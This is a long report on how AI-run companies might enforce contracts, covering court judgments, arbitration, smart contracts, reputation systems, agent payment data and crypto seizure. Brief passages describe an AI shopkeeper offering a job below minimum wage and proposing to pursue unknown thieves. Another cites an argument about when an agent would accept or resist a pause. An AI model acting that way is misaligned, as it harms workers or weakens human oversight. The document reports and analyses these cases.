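This treaty first requires a link between the case and the court that decided it. For example, a judgment against a company usually qualifies for recognition if the company was resident in that court's country. A company is resident in any country where it has its registered seat, central administration or main place of business, and in the country under whose law it was formed. Even with such a link, a court asked to recognise the judgment may refuse if the defendant did not get notice in time to prepare, the winner obtained the judgment by fraud, the case broke an agreement to sue elsewhere, or the judgment conflicts with certain other judgments.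 It may also refuse if recognition would be "manifestly incompatible" with its country's public policy.

The treaty also does not cover rulings on whether a company validly exists, and a court may refuse to enforce a judgment to the extent that it rests on such a ruling. A supplier can therefore object that the foreign court should never have accepted an AI-run company as a party. The New York Convention has no matching exception, so an AI-run company will often do better with an arbitral award than with a court judgment.

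### One dispute in four countries

Suppose the kitchen-scale business is a company in country A, where the law lets an AI agent run it without any human in control. Its supplier is in country B, where a statute denies legal personality to AI. The company holds $25,000 in a stablecoin, a crypto token pegged to a currency, and the issuer is in country C. The company also has $50,000 worth of scales in a warehouse in country D. The supplier has taken a $30,000 deposit and delivered nothing.

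If the contract names A's courts, the judge in A will ask whether that clause covers the claim and whether the supplier broke the contract. The company exists under A's law, so its status causes no difficulty. The company may win by default because the supplier doesn't appear, but the supplier has no assets in A to seize.

The judge in B will ask who the claimant is. If the statute resembles Idaho's, it doesn't affect companies, so the company from A can probably sue directly or ask for recognition of its judgment. If the statute also bars companies that no human controls, B's court can dismiss a direct claim and can also refuse to recognize the judgment, because that judgment depends on the company's existence. If the company has an arbitration award instead, the supplier would have to rely mainly on public policy to resist it, and the judge would have to explain why a local business may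 keep $30,000 for nothing. The company would have a reasonable chance if identifiable people own it and a poor one if nobody does.

The courts of C and D can't help the company, unless the supplier happens to keep money there.

Now suppose the supplier delivered and the company never paid the $40,000 invoice. The supplier can probably sue at home, where the contract required payment. But B's statute could hurt the supplier it was meant to protect. If the judge decides that the company does not exist, there is nobody to order to pay, and courts elsewhere will not enforce a judgment against a nonexistent party. B would do better to let such companies be sued, even if it does not let them sue. The supplier could also win an arbitration award against the company, because an arbitrator would not be bound by B's statute in the same way and the company could hardly argue that it lacked legal capacity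 after accepting the scales.

The judge in D will ask whether D recognises the supplier's judgment or award, and then whether the company owns the scales. A bank with a registered security interest would be paid first. It matters very little whether D lets AI agents run companies formed there. If a forced sale brings 60% of the stock's value, the supplier gets $30,000 and is still owed $10,000.

It has to go to C for that. The judge there will ask whether the court has power over the issuer, whether the tokens belong to the company, and whether there is a risk that they will disappear before the case ends. A freezing order from another country will not settle these questions, because the Hague Convention does not cover temporary orders, so C applies its own law. The issuer must also be technically able to block the tokens, as many issuers are.

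Forum shopping helps the company much more as a defendant than as a claimant. The company could not choose where its supplier kept money, so B decided whether the company got its deposit back. But it can choose where to keep its own money, and could swap the stablecoin for a token with no issuer or hold its savings in a country that rarely enforces foreign judgments. Forum shopping therefore only modestly weakens a state's power to refuse an agent's claims, but it leaves the state able to compel payment only from property that has to stay within reach, such as stock near the customers.

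This also limits how far countries can undercut each other. A dozen countries with equally good courts would be interchangeable only if each could reach the supplier's bank account. The company could deal only with suppliers in friendly countries, but it would give up the prices offered by suppliers elsewhere. Suppliers can also respond by asking for payment in advance or a guarantee from a bank in B.

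The supplier might prefer to pursue the human behind the company, but would first have to identify that person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity system for AI agents in China in which separate institutions would each hold part of the information needed to trace an agent to a person.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* notes that such an identity means nothing abroad without agreements between countries, and that none exist yet. It also argues that a country with a strong rule of law should reject tracing requests from one without it, unless they come with equivalent legal safeguards. If countries follow that advice, a supplier in a country with a weak rule of law may never learn who owes it money.

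### Arbitration built for machines

A $218 order isn't worth a lawsuit in four countries, so several organisations are building cheaper procedures for agents. The most established is the American Arbitration Association, a large nonprofit that resolves disputes privately. Its president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman wrote a 2026 paper on the subject, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*.

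The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* argues that the market will not produce the necessary legal infrastructure by itself. It predicts that courts will apply doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. One such doctrine is ratification, under which a company that knowingly keeps the benefits of an unauthorised deal can become bound by it. The paper also warns of class actions if one error repeats across millions of purchases, according to Vaughn's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* (2026). The Association sells arbitration, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the problem of repeated errors is real.

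In June 2026 the Association and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording what agents agree to. Google, IBM and the stablecoin issuer Circle are among the contributors. Before paying, an agent fetches the terms and computes their fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The payment includes this fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the supplier later produces a version with payment due in six days instead of sixty, its fingerprint won't match the one in the payment.

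The terms can also name the governing law and the method of resolving disputes, so agents could compare forums as easily as prices. But the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". It proves what the terms were, but someone still has to decide whether they bind a principal, and a court has to act if the loser will not pay. The protocol's specification, *Level 4*, leaves the means of enforcement open. For large numbers of small payments, it suggests having trusted software compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, because a dispute afterwards would cost too much.

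The Association's AI arbitrator, launched in November 2025, began with construction disputes that both sides agree to have decided on documents alone. The software analyses the submissions and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. The result is an ordinary award, so the winner needs a court to enforce it if the loser refuses to pay.

Whether a human signs an arbitral award can affect whether courts in other countries recognize it. French law, for example, requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a human. The New York Convention contains no such rule, but if the courts at the seat set aside an award because software made it, courts elsewhere may refuse to recognize it too. Two companies that want a fully automated arbitrator would have to choose a seat that allows one, and courts in the country where the assets are held could still refuse the award on public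 policy grounds.

Kleros, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, replaces the arbitrator with jurors whom its software draws at random from people who have deposited tokens. A larger deposit improves the odds of being drawn. The jurors read the evidence online and vote. Those who vote with the majority earn fees and receive part of the deposits of those who don't. A juror who expects the others to judge the evidence honestly therefore has a reason to do the same.

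Someone could try to buy the result. If an attacker owns 20% of the deposited tokens and a case has three jurors, the chance that the attacker controls at least two of them is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

Each appeal roughly doubles the number of jurors. The attacker's chance of controlling a majority falls to about 3% with seven jurors and about 0.4% with fifteen. This assumes the other jurors decide independently. Kleros does not generally check that jurors are human, and if most of them asked the same AI model for an answer, fifteen votes might be little more reliable than one. The same doubt applies to the Internet Court, a crypto-based service that Vaughn describes as using 1,001 AI validators to decide cases for under $1.50. Vaughn appears to be an AI writer, so these figures need confirmation.

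If both sides have already locked the disputed money in a smart contract, Kleros can pay the winner without a court. The loser might still sue to get the money back, but would have to find the winner first. If the money is elsewhere, the winner needs a court to enforce the Kleros vote.

A Mexican case shows one way to get a Kleros vote enforced. A landlord and a tenant had agreed that a human arbitrator would put any dispute to Kleros and follow the jurors' decision. In a dispute over unpaid rent, the jurors sided with the landlord, the arbitrator wrote their decision into an ordinary award, and a Mexican court enforced it in 2021. The court seems not to have decided whether anonymous jurors can be arbitrators, so the case is weak evidence that a court would enforce a Kleros vote without an arbitrator's award. The landlord also wanted the property back, and a smart contract could not have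 removed the tenant.

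## How much trade can run on code and reputation without courts?

Most trades don't involve disputes like evicting a tenant who refuses to leave. Code can replace a court fairly well when both sides do their part within minutes, and reputation can often replace one when they expect to trade again. Both are much weaker in trades that involve long-term credit, leases or property, where a court adds the most.

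### How a smart contract holds a payment

Suppose the kitchen-scale business wants $50,000 worth of scales from a supplier it has never dealt with. It could pay through a smart contract as follows:

1. The two sides choose a program that states the price, the event that releases the money, a deadline, and who gets the money if the deadline passes.
2. One of them puts the program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. They all run the same program on the same inputs, so no single computer can change the result.
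3. The business sends $50,000 in stablecoins to the program. From then on, neither side can move the money alone.
4. The supplier sees that the money is there and ships the scales.
5. The business confirms delivery with a digital signature, or a delivery company's data feed reports it, and the program pays the supplier.
6. If neither happens before the deadline, the program returns the money to the business.

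The supplier no longer needs a court to get paid, because the business can't spend the money elsewhere after the scales have left the factory.

This works even better when the goods are digital too. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes a system in which agents sell each other data. The seller's agent proposes a licence, the buyer's agent can make a counter-offer, and the buyer accepts by creating a token that records the final terms. The seller can deliver the data in the same step, so neither side has to go first. The agents can also record each draft on the blockchain, which stops either from later denying what it offered.

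Even so, the licence has fields for governing law, jurisdiction and dispute resolution, and Muttoni and Zhao add a "legal wrapper" for enforcement outside the blockchain. The seller needs one because no program can stop a buyer from copying data it already has. They also write that the wrapper creates legal personhood for agents. This is wrong under current law, because only a state can grant legal personhood.

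### What the program cannot settle

A smart contract can read only what is on its blockchain. To use an outside fact, such as a delivery or a market price, it needs a service called an oracle to supply it. If the oracle is wrong, the contract still acts on the wrong information. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrongly configured oracle that led to a loss of $1.78 million at Moonwell, a crypto lending service.

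Accurate data may not be enough either. If only the business can confirm delivery, it can take the scales, say nothing and collect its refund at the deadline. If the supplier gets the money unless the business objects, the business can object falsely. A delivery company's feed would show that a box arrived, but not whether the scales inside weigh correctly. The two sides can name someone to decide, such as the jurors of Kleros, but then the trade depends on the jurors' judgement as well as on code.

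Contracts also leave gaps. Suppose a strike closes the port and the scales arrive on day 61, a day after the program refunded the business. A court could ask what the parties meant or excuse a short delay, but the program applies the rule as written. Its programmers could add more rules, but they can't foresee everything, and each added rule could contain a mistake.

Unsecured credit is a bigger gap. A program can pay out only what it holds, so it can't collect from a borrower who has locked up nothing. Crypto lenders therefore demand collateral worth more than the loan. That suits someone who owns crypto and wants dollars for a while, but it doesn't help a shop that wants sixty days' credit on $40,000 of stock, usually because it doesn't have $40,000 to spare.

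Another difficulty with ownership of land and goods is that it has to bind people who never agreed to anything. A token may record that the business owns the scales in a warehouse, but if the warehouse company's creditors take them, the business needs a state that will accept the token as proof of ownership and send someone to recover the scales.

### What it costs to replace trust with money

Where code does work, somebody has to lock up money. If the business could otherwise earn 12% a year on its money, locking up $50,000 for 60 days costs

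$50,000 × 0.12 × 60/365 = $986.

If the supplier also posts a $50,000 bond, which it loses if it doesn't deliver, the two sides together bear twice that.

| Trade | Money locked | Time | Cost at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of two digital assets | $50,000 | 10 minutes | $0.11 |
| Stock order, buyer's money locked | $50,000 | 60 days | $986 |
| Stock order, both sides post bonds | $100,000 | 60 days | $1,973 |
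| Guarantee for a five-year lease | $1,000,000 | 5 years | $600,000 |

If the locked money earned 4% interest, the 60-day order's cost would fall to $658 and the guarantee's from $120,000 to $80,000 a year.

Whether the lock is worth $986 depends on how risky the deal is without it. Suppose one supplier in a hundred takes the money and disappears, and a court recovers half of what it took. The expected loss on a $50,000 order is then $250, so the lock is not worth $986 to a buyer who can use the court. If five suppliers in a hundred disappear and there is no court, the expected loss is $2,500 and the lock is well worth buying. The lock is therefore most useful to strangers trading where courts are poor, and a waste of money for reliable firms trading where courts are good.

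The two sides can also reduce the locked sum by splitting the deal. If the supplier ships a tenth of the scales at a time, the business locks up only $5,000. This works for anything that can be delivered in small pieces, such as computing time or search results. It doesn't work for a custom mould that costs $200,000 before it produces the first scale, or for a tenant who needs a warehouse for five years.

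This makes code practical for swaps of digital assets, purchases of data and computing, and perhaps one-off stock orders between strangers with cash to spare. It is very expensive for long commitments. At 12% a year, a $1 million guarantee costs more than $1 million after eight years and four months, and anyone who can lock up $1 million for that long probably doesn't need much credit.

### How people trade without judges

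Reputation ties up no money, and businesses have long relied on it even where courts were available. Stewart Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). Buyers and sellers often exchanged forms with contradictory terms and went ahead with the order anyway. One packaging manufacturer sampled its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that each year about 60% to 75% had no binding contract or no agreement on the detailed terms.

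These firms seldom used lawyers or courts to settle disputes. Only five of the 12 purchasing agents Macaulay interviewed, and two of the 10 sales managers, had been in a dispute in which both sides negotiated through lawyers. None had been in one that went to trial. The firms wanted to keep their customers and suppliers, and to protect their reputations, because people in the same trade talked to each other. Lawsuits were more likely when the relationship was ending anyway, as when a manufacturer dropped a dealer.

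Macaulay called the study preliminary, and the companies were mostly manufacturers in Wisconsin. All of them could have sued, so the study shows that firms rarely use courts, but not how they would have behaved without them.

For *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), Lisa Bernstein interviewed diamond dealers in New York, whose club had about 2,000 members. They often agreed on large deals with a handshake. Members had to take grievances to the club's own arbitrators instead of a court. The club received around 150 disputes a year, and about 85% settled before a hearing. If a member didn't pay an award, the club posted the fact in its trading hall and told diamond exchanges in other countries. This could end the member's career.

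In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001), Bernstein found a similar system among American cotton merchants and mills. Their trade associations had detailed rules on quality and delivery, arbitrators who knew cotton, and the power to expel members who ignored an award.

Both systems depended on controlling who could join. A diamond dealer who cheated couldn't return under another name, because the club asked for references and many members knew each other's families. The winner of an arbitration award could also ask a court to enforce it. These private systems replaced courts in deciding disputes much more than in seizing assets.

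Illegal online drug markets are a harder test, because the traders can't go to court and don't know each other's names. For *Traveling the Silk Road* (2013), Nicolas Christin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected almost six months of data from the Silk Road market in 2012. The market held buyers' payments until the goods arrived, and buyers rated the sellers. Christin found that 97.8% of ratings were positive. V. Bhaskar, Robin Linacre and Stephen Machin studied more than 1.5 million sales on several such markets in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (2019). Few sales had bad ratings, and sellers who received them lost business and often left.

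Ratings probably make these markets look more honest than they were, because cheated buyers may not bother to leave one and sellers can write their own. The evidence still suggests that escrow and reputation can support many small trades between anonymous people. The main risk was that whoever held the money could steal it. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then the largest of these markets, disappeared with about $12 million of their users' money. A smart contract would have made that theft harder, because no operator would have needed to hold the money. But someone would still have had to judge complaints about the goods, and none of these markets offered anything like sixty days' credit or a lease.

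### What AI agents have managed so far

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run a small shop in its office with an AI shopkeeper called Claudius. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money at first but improved after Claudius got better models and tools. One tool let it collect payment before ordering goods, so customers could not leave it with items nobody had paid for.

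Payment in advance doesn't stop shoplifting. When an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Humans still approved its purchases, and Anthropic writes that the agents needed a lot of human support.

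The agents also nearly agreed to lock in a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions. If the January price was higher or lower, one side would pay the other the difference, which at $0.80 a pound would be $60. An employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A court would refuse to enforce this one, but a smart contract could easily carry it out, needing only a price feed and a small deposit from each side. Code therefore weakens a state's power to stop banned deals by refusing to enforce them, although regulators could still fine the people involved if they found them.

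Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining between agents. Each of 69 employees had an agent that bought and sold belongings for them, with no human approval of any deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. But the employees were colleagues, and the company had promised that the exchanges would go ahead and settled the accounts itself. So although the experiment is good evidence that agents can reach agreements, it provides almost no evidence about what happens when someone breaks one.

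In two other versions of the market, some people had a weaker model acting for them. Across all the versions, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. This is a problem for reputation systems, because people who don't notice a loss can't leave a bad review about it.

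Reputation also depends on buyers comparing sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which agents search for businesses, negotiate and pay. The agents tended to accept the first offer they got, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. Dishonest sellers could also trick some of the models into paying them. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well shop more carefully. Scores have clearly improved on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated year of running a vending machine, where GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, compared with $10,937 for the older Claude Opus 4.7.

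Businesses with premises still depend on people who can sign contracts. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) notes that Andon Labs signed the lease for a café in Stockholm before an agent took over the café. The company did the same for Luna's shop in San Francisco.

### Millions of payments, very little money

Agents already make many payments that will never come before a court. Most of the public data on these payments comes from x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent asks a website for data, receives a price, and sends a signed authorisation to pay in stablecoins. Another company, called a facilitator, puts the payment on the blockchain and covers the fee.

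Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, cites Chainalysis, an analysis company, on the growth of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. x402 had handled only about 1,500 payments there by mid-2025, but a little over a year later the total had passed 138 million. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. Around 90% of the active wallets in Chainalysis's sample received more money within 30 days, which suggests that developers are using them for ongoing work.

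Most of these payments are probably not trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), Ling, Zhou and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days. They traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went afterwards. In 21.2% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Independent trade was worth at least $187,861, the sum that reached services with a public listing, and at most $20.3 million. The upper figure is about $72,000 a day, roughly what one large supermarket takes in.

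Later data shows a similar pattern. The analytics company Bitquery found that two repeating loops made up 83% of the agent payments in its August 2026 count. One wallet had sent 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days.

The payer may not be an AI agent either, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers from $52.7 million of x402 payments. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like the work of agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. This may be too low, because the tests count a wallet as a script if it always pays the same price, which an agent with a single task might also do.

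These numbers are weak evidence about whether code can replace courts. An agent that pays 10 cents for worthless data stops buying, and nobody would have sued over 10 cents anyway. x402 replaces the card network, whose fee can be higher than the price of the data. Even if these payments grew a thousandfold, courts would lose very little leverage unless agents also began to use code for stock, credit and rent.

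Smart contracts that hold money until an agent finishes a job would be better evidence, but there is much less data on them. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a little-known data site, counts 17,831 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain since June 2025, with 156 still open. That would mean more than 99% have closed, though not necessarily that both sides were satisfied.

### Does AI make private enforcement cheaper?

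AI could reduce the cost of private enforcement. In a dispute over a $218 order, a model might review the messages, photographs and delivery records for less than a dollar. An agent can check every delivery instead of a sample, read thousands of reviews before it buys, and keep a complete log of what it promised. Markets that used these abilities well could decide disputes that never reach court, and extend something like the diamond club's reputation system to strangers.

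But cheating also becomes easier. A supplier that never shipped anything can generate convincing photographs of 2,000 scales, and a model that judges disputes may accept them as genuine. If a market uses the same model for every dispute, cheaters can reuse any trick that works.

The risk of losing its record can discourage an agent from misconduct, much as exclusion from courts can, according to law professor Wulf Kaal's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026). Kaal adds that an agent may prefer to accept a temporary pause rather than resist and risk its record, as long as enough of what it wants can wait. An indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it. The incentives to behave well and to accept a pause also weaken if someone might wrongly destroy the record, by mistake or for their own benefit.

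An agent has much less reason to behave well if it could lose its good record through no fault of its own. Suppose the record brings in an extra $1,000 a month, and a dollar next month is worth 99 cents today. If the record is safe, the future income from it is worth $99,000 today. If there is a 5% chance each month that a rival's false reviews or a platform's error will wipe it out, that value falls to about $15,800. One way to protect the record is to let the agent's principal sue whoever destroyed it, so a private reputation system may work better when courts can hear such claims.

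A more serious objection is that identities are easy to create. A standard called ERC-8004 provides a public register that gives each agent an identity on a blockchain and lets others rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and listed a service.

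The ratings were worse, with 98.7% to 100% of them lacking any evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues traced which wallets had funded the reviewers and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probably belonging to coordinated groups. When they removed those reviewers' ratings on Base, 87% of the rated agents had no ratings left. One false rating, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, was typically enough to lift an agent's score above 90 out of 100. Shared funding doesn't prove that one person controls all the wallets, since a platform may fund its customers' wallets from one account, but this doesn't affect the cost of a false rating.

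Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting ratings only with proof of a payment or a completed task. Proof of payment would help less than it seems, because someone can fake purchases by moving money between their own wallets and paying only the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments in their study this way for about $355,583 in fees, or about a quarter of a cent per payment.

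Under ERC-8004, an identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a cheat could buy one with an excellent record. An owner can also keep the identity but replace the model behind it with a cheaper one, so that the record describes an agent that no longer does the work.

Copies can also strengthen reputation if they share a name. When a developer runs a million copies under its own brand, misconduct by one can drive customers away from all the rest. A principal with a well-known business faces a similar risk. Reputation therefore seems likely to work better for companies and people than for individual agents. Xiong and colleagues also want to limit the influence of each principal rather than each address, but that requires knowing who the principals are. Hodge notes that owners declare their agents voluntarily, that nobody verifies the declarations, and that most owners don't make one.

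A market could let agents trade anonymously if it took a large deposit from each new agent and confiscated it after misconduct. The deposit would have to exceed what an agent could gain by cheating, so the 12% a year would apply again. Alternatively, the market could admit only traders whom someone can identify, as the diamond dealers did, but a court can usually find those traders too.

### Can the law reach running code?

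Two cases suggest that how much trade can run without courts depends on whether anyone can still change the code. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that makes crypto payments hard to trace, because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. The sanctions covered its smart contracts. Joseph Van Loon and five other users sued.

In Van Loon v Department of the Treasury, a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for the users in November 2024. The law allowed the Treasury to block "property" in which a foreign person or group has an interest. The developers had given up all power to change or stop some of the contracts, so nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The court held that these contracts were not property and that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. It said Congress should close any gaps in the law. The Treasury lifted the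 sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling concerned only one statute, and people who write or use such code are still subject to the law. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges. But the judges observed that the contracts had kept running throughout the sanctions. Even if the Treasury had won, it could have deterred law-abiding Americans from using the code but could not have switched it off.

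An English case ended differently. In February 2022 a thief took about $320 million in crypto from Wormhole, a service that connects blockchains, and later put some of it into smart contracts through a platform called Oasis. On 21 February 2023 the High Court in London ordered the company behind Oasis to take all necessary steps to recover certain assets. The company could still change part of its system, and used that power to move the assets to a court-authorised third party. Blockworks put their value at about $225 million. Oasis said afterwards that this was possible only because of a design weakness it had not known about.

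The order worked without the thief's name or cooperation because the court could direct it at a company. It would not have worked against code that nobody can change, like the contracts in Van Loon. An agent that wants to escape courts therefore has a reason to prefer such code.

An autonomous AI's counterparties may not share its preference for unchangeable code. If an oracle fails or the program contains an error, nobody can repair it, and a supplier with $50,000 locked inside could lose the full amount. Many traders would probably accept the risk of a court order in return for having someone who can fix mistakes.

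Even when a court can't direct an order to anyone behind a program, it can sometimes also direct one to the company that issues the money the program uses. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value sent through x402 was in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle.

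## Can courts seize crypto assets that an AI agent controls?

A court can often stop a payment in USDC with an order to Circle, its issuer, but other crypto assets can be much harder to seize. A court can seize an asset only if the law treats it as property, someone can move or block it, and the court can enforce its order against that person or company.

Suppose the kitchen-scale business has $100,000 in crypto and still owes its manufacturer the $40,000. Property law now mostly favors the manufacturer, so its chances of collecting depend mainly on how the business holds the crypto.

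### Is a crypto token property?

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things people can physically possess, such as kitchen scales, and rights they can enforce by suing, such as a bank balance. Bitcoin fits neither, because nobody can touch it and it isn't a claim against anyone. English judges have still treated crypto tokens as property since 2019, often in urgent hearings where nobody argued the other side.

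The one substantive rule in the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025), which has applied since 2 December 2025, is that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither traditional category. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that this follows the recent cases and removes the remaining doubt. The Act doesn't list which digital things qualify, so judges still have to decide.

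American states have more detailed rules. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for business transactions, covers electronic records that a person can control, including bitcoin and ether, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code*. New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026. Thirty-two other states and the District of Columbia have adopted the amendments, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025), though another law firm counts 33.

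Under Article 12, a person controls a token if they can enjoy substantially all of its benefit, prevent others from doing so, transfer these powers to someone else, and show that they have them. A cryptographic key can serve as proof. Control has two consequences for creditors:

- Someone who pays for a token, gets control of it in good faith and knows of no other claim to it takes it free of earlier claims. If a thief spends stolen ether on scales, an innocent seller can keep the ether, so the victim has to act before the thief spends it.
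- A lender that has control of a token comes before a lender that has only filed a notice in a public register. The manufacturer could therefore ask for control of $40,000 in stablecoins before it ships, though the business would then have that money locked up for sixty days.

The UNIDROIT Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law (2023) offer other countries rules similar to Article 12 of the US Uniform Commercial Code. UNIDROIT is an intergovernmental organisation in Rome that drafts model rules for private law. Like Article 12, its Principles allow digital assets to be property, define them by whether they can be controlled, and protect innocent buyers. The Principles have no force until a country adopts them. Neither the Principles nor Article 12 includes a procedure for an unpaid creditor to seize a token, and the Principles leave that procedure to each country's own law.

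Article 12 defines control as something a person has. If an agent has the only key and no person can use it, probably nobody has control in this sense. The tokens may still be property, but the court has no obvious person it can order to hand them over.

### Freezing assets when nobody knows the owner

English courts let claimants sue "persons unknown" if the claim describes them well enough, for example as the people who control a particular wallet. A typical case goes like this:

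1. Analysts follow the tokens across the blockchain to the wallet or exchange that now has them.
2. The claimant applies to a judge without warning the other side, who could otherwise move the tokens. In return, the claimant has to reveal facts that hurt its own case and usually has to promise compensation if the order turns out to be wrong.
3. The judge forbids the unknown persons to move the tokens and can order an exchange to disclose who owns an account. Since October 2022, a procedural rule has made it easier to seek this information from exchanges abroad.
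4. The claimant serves the papers by a method likely to reach the other side, such as email. In D'Aloia v Persons Unknown (2022), the High Court also allowed service by sending a token to the wallets in question.

These cases usually involve theft. A victim can claim that the tokens still belong to them and ask for an order protecting those tokens. The manufacturer can't, because it is owed money and never owned the business's crypto. It needs an ordinary freezing order, which requires showing a good arguable case and a real risk that the business will hide or spend its assets. Such applications often cost tens of thousands of pounds, which makes them a poor way to recover $40,000.

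Even theft victims can lose their case if they cannot trace the stolen assets. In 2024 the court held that the stablecoins Fabrizio D'Aloia had lost were property, but it rejected his claim against Bitkub, a Thai exchange, because he could not prove that his tokens were among those that reached it.

If an agent has no owner, it is also hard to identify a defendant. In Cameron v Liverpool Victoria (2019), a case about a hit-and-run driver, the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant normally can't sue someone whom nobody can identify or notify. When the thief is human, a wallet address partly solves this, because the claimant can sue the "persons who control this wallet" and notify them with a message attached to a token sent to it. But if only software controls the wallet, that phrase describes nobody. The agent might read the message, but it still wouldn't be a legal person whom the claimant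 could sue.

The claimant usually won't know this when applying for the order, so a judge would probably grant it anyway. The order could still be useful, because anyone who knows about it and deliberately helps break it risks punishment. The claimant can send a copy to every exchange and issuer that might deal with the wallet.

### Three ways to hold $100,000

| How the business holds it | Who can move or block it | What a court can do | Main weakness |
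|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at an exchange | The exchange | Order the exchange to freeze the account and pay | The exchange may be abroad and uncooperative |
| Stablecoin in self-custody | The key holder can move it; the issuer can block it | Order the issuer to freeze it | The key holder can swap it for something else first |
| Bitcoin in self-custody | Only the key holder | Order the key holder to hand it over | There may be no person to order |

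An exchange balance is much like a bank balance. The exchange usually pools customers' deposits and records what it owes each of them. In an affidavit for one American seizure warrant, the Justice Department asked for everything in a single Binance account, identified by user number, email address and name. An exchange that has checked its customer's identity can also give the manufacturer the name of someone to sue.

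Self-custody means that the holder keeps the secret keys instead of leaving them with a company. The issuers of the best-known stablecoins can still freeze tokens held this way. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) explains that the programs behind USDC and Tether's USDT include a blacklist that the issuer controls. Tokens at a blacklisted address cannot leave it. The blacklist affects only that issuer's tokens, so any bitcoin in the same wallet can still be moved.

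A freeze alone doesn't pay the manufacturer. The issuer also has to either destroy ("burn") the frozen tokens and issue new ones to the manufacturer, or pay the manufacturer the dollars that back them.

Bitcoin has no issuer that a court could order to freeze or transfer coins. The computers that maintain its blockchain accept any transaction signed with the right private key, and nobody can realistically guess a properly generated key. To seize bitcoin, a court therefore needs the key or someone who has it.

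### The American duty to obey

Most freezes so far have depended on issuers' willingness to cooperate with the authorities, backed by sanctions law and court warrants. Under the US GENIUS Act of July 2025, an issuer may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to comply with "lawful orders", including orders to freeze coins, and will comply with them. American exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can and will do the same, so the Act also puts pressure on Tether, which is based in El Salvador.

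The Act will take effect on 18 January 2027, together with the main rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that this rule covers reserves, redemption and custody. On 21 October the OCC said its rules on money laundering and sanctions would come separately.

The Treasury proposed its own rules on those subjects in April 2026. Business Law Today's *From Money Transmitters to PPSIs* gave 18 July as the expected date for the final version. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), orders under the proposal would reach tokens that strangers trade with each other as well as those an issuer sells to its own customers. This matters for agents because most have probably never dealt with Circle directly.

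According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026), an issuer would have to act only if the order identified the tokens or wallet with "reasonable particularity". An order to freeze "everything the scale business owns" would probably fail this test. The manufacturer would first have to find the wallet's address, which may be easy if the business has ever paid the manufacturer in crypto.

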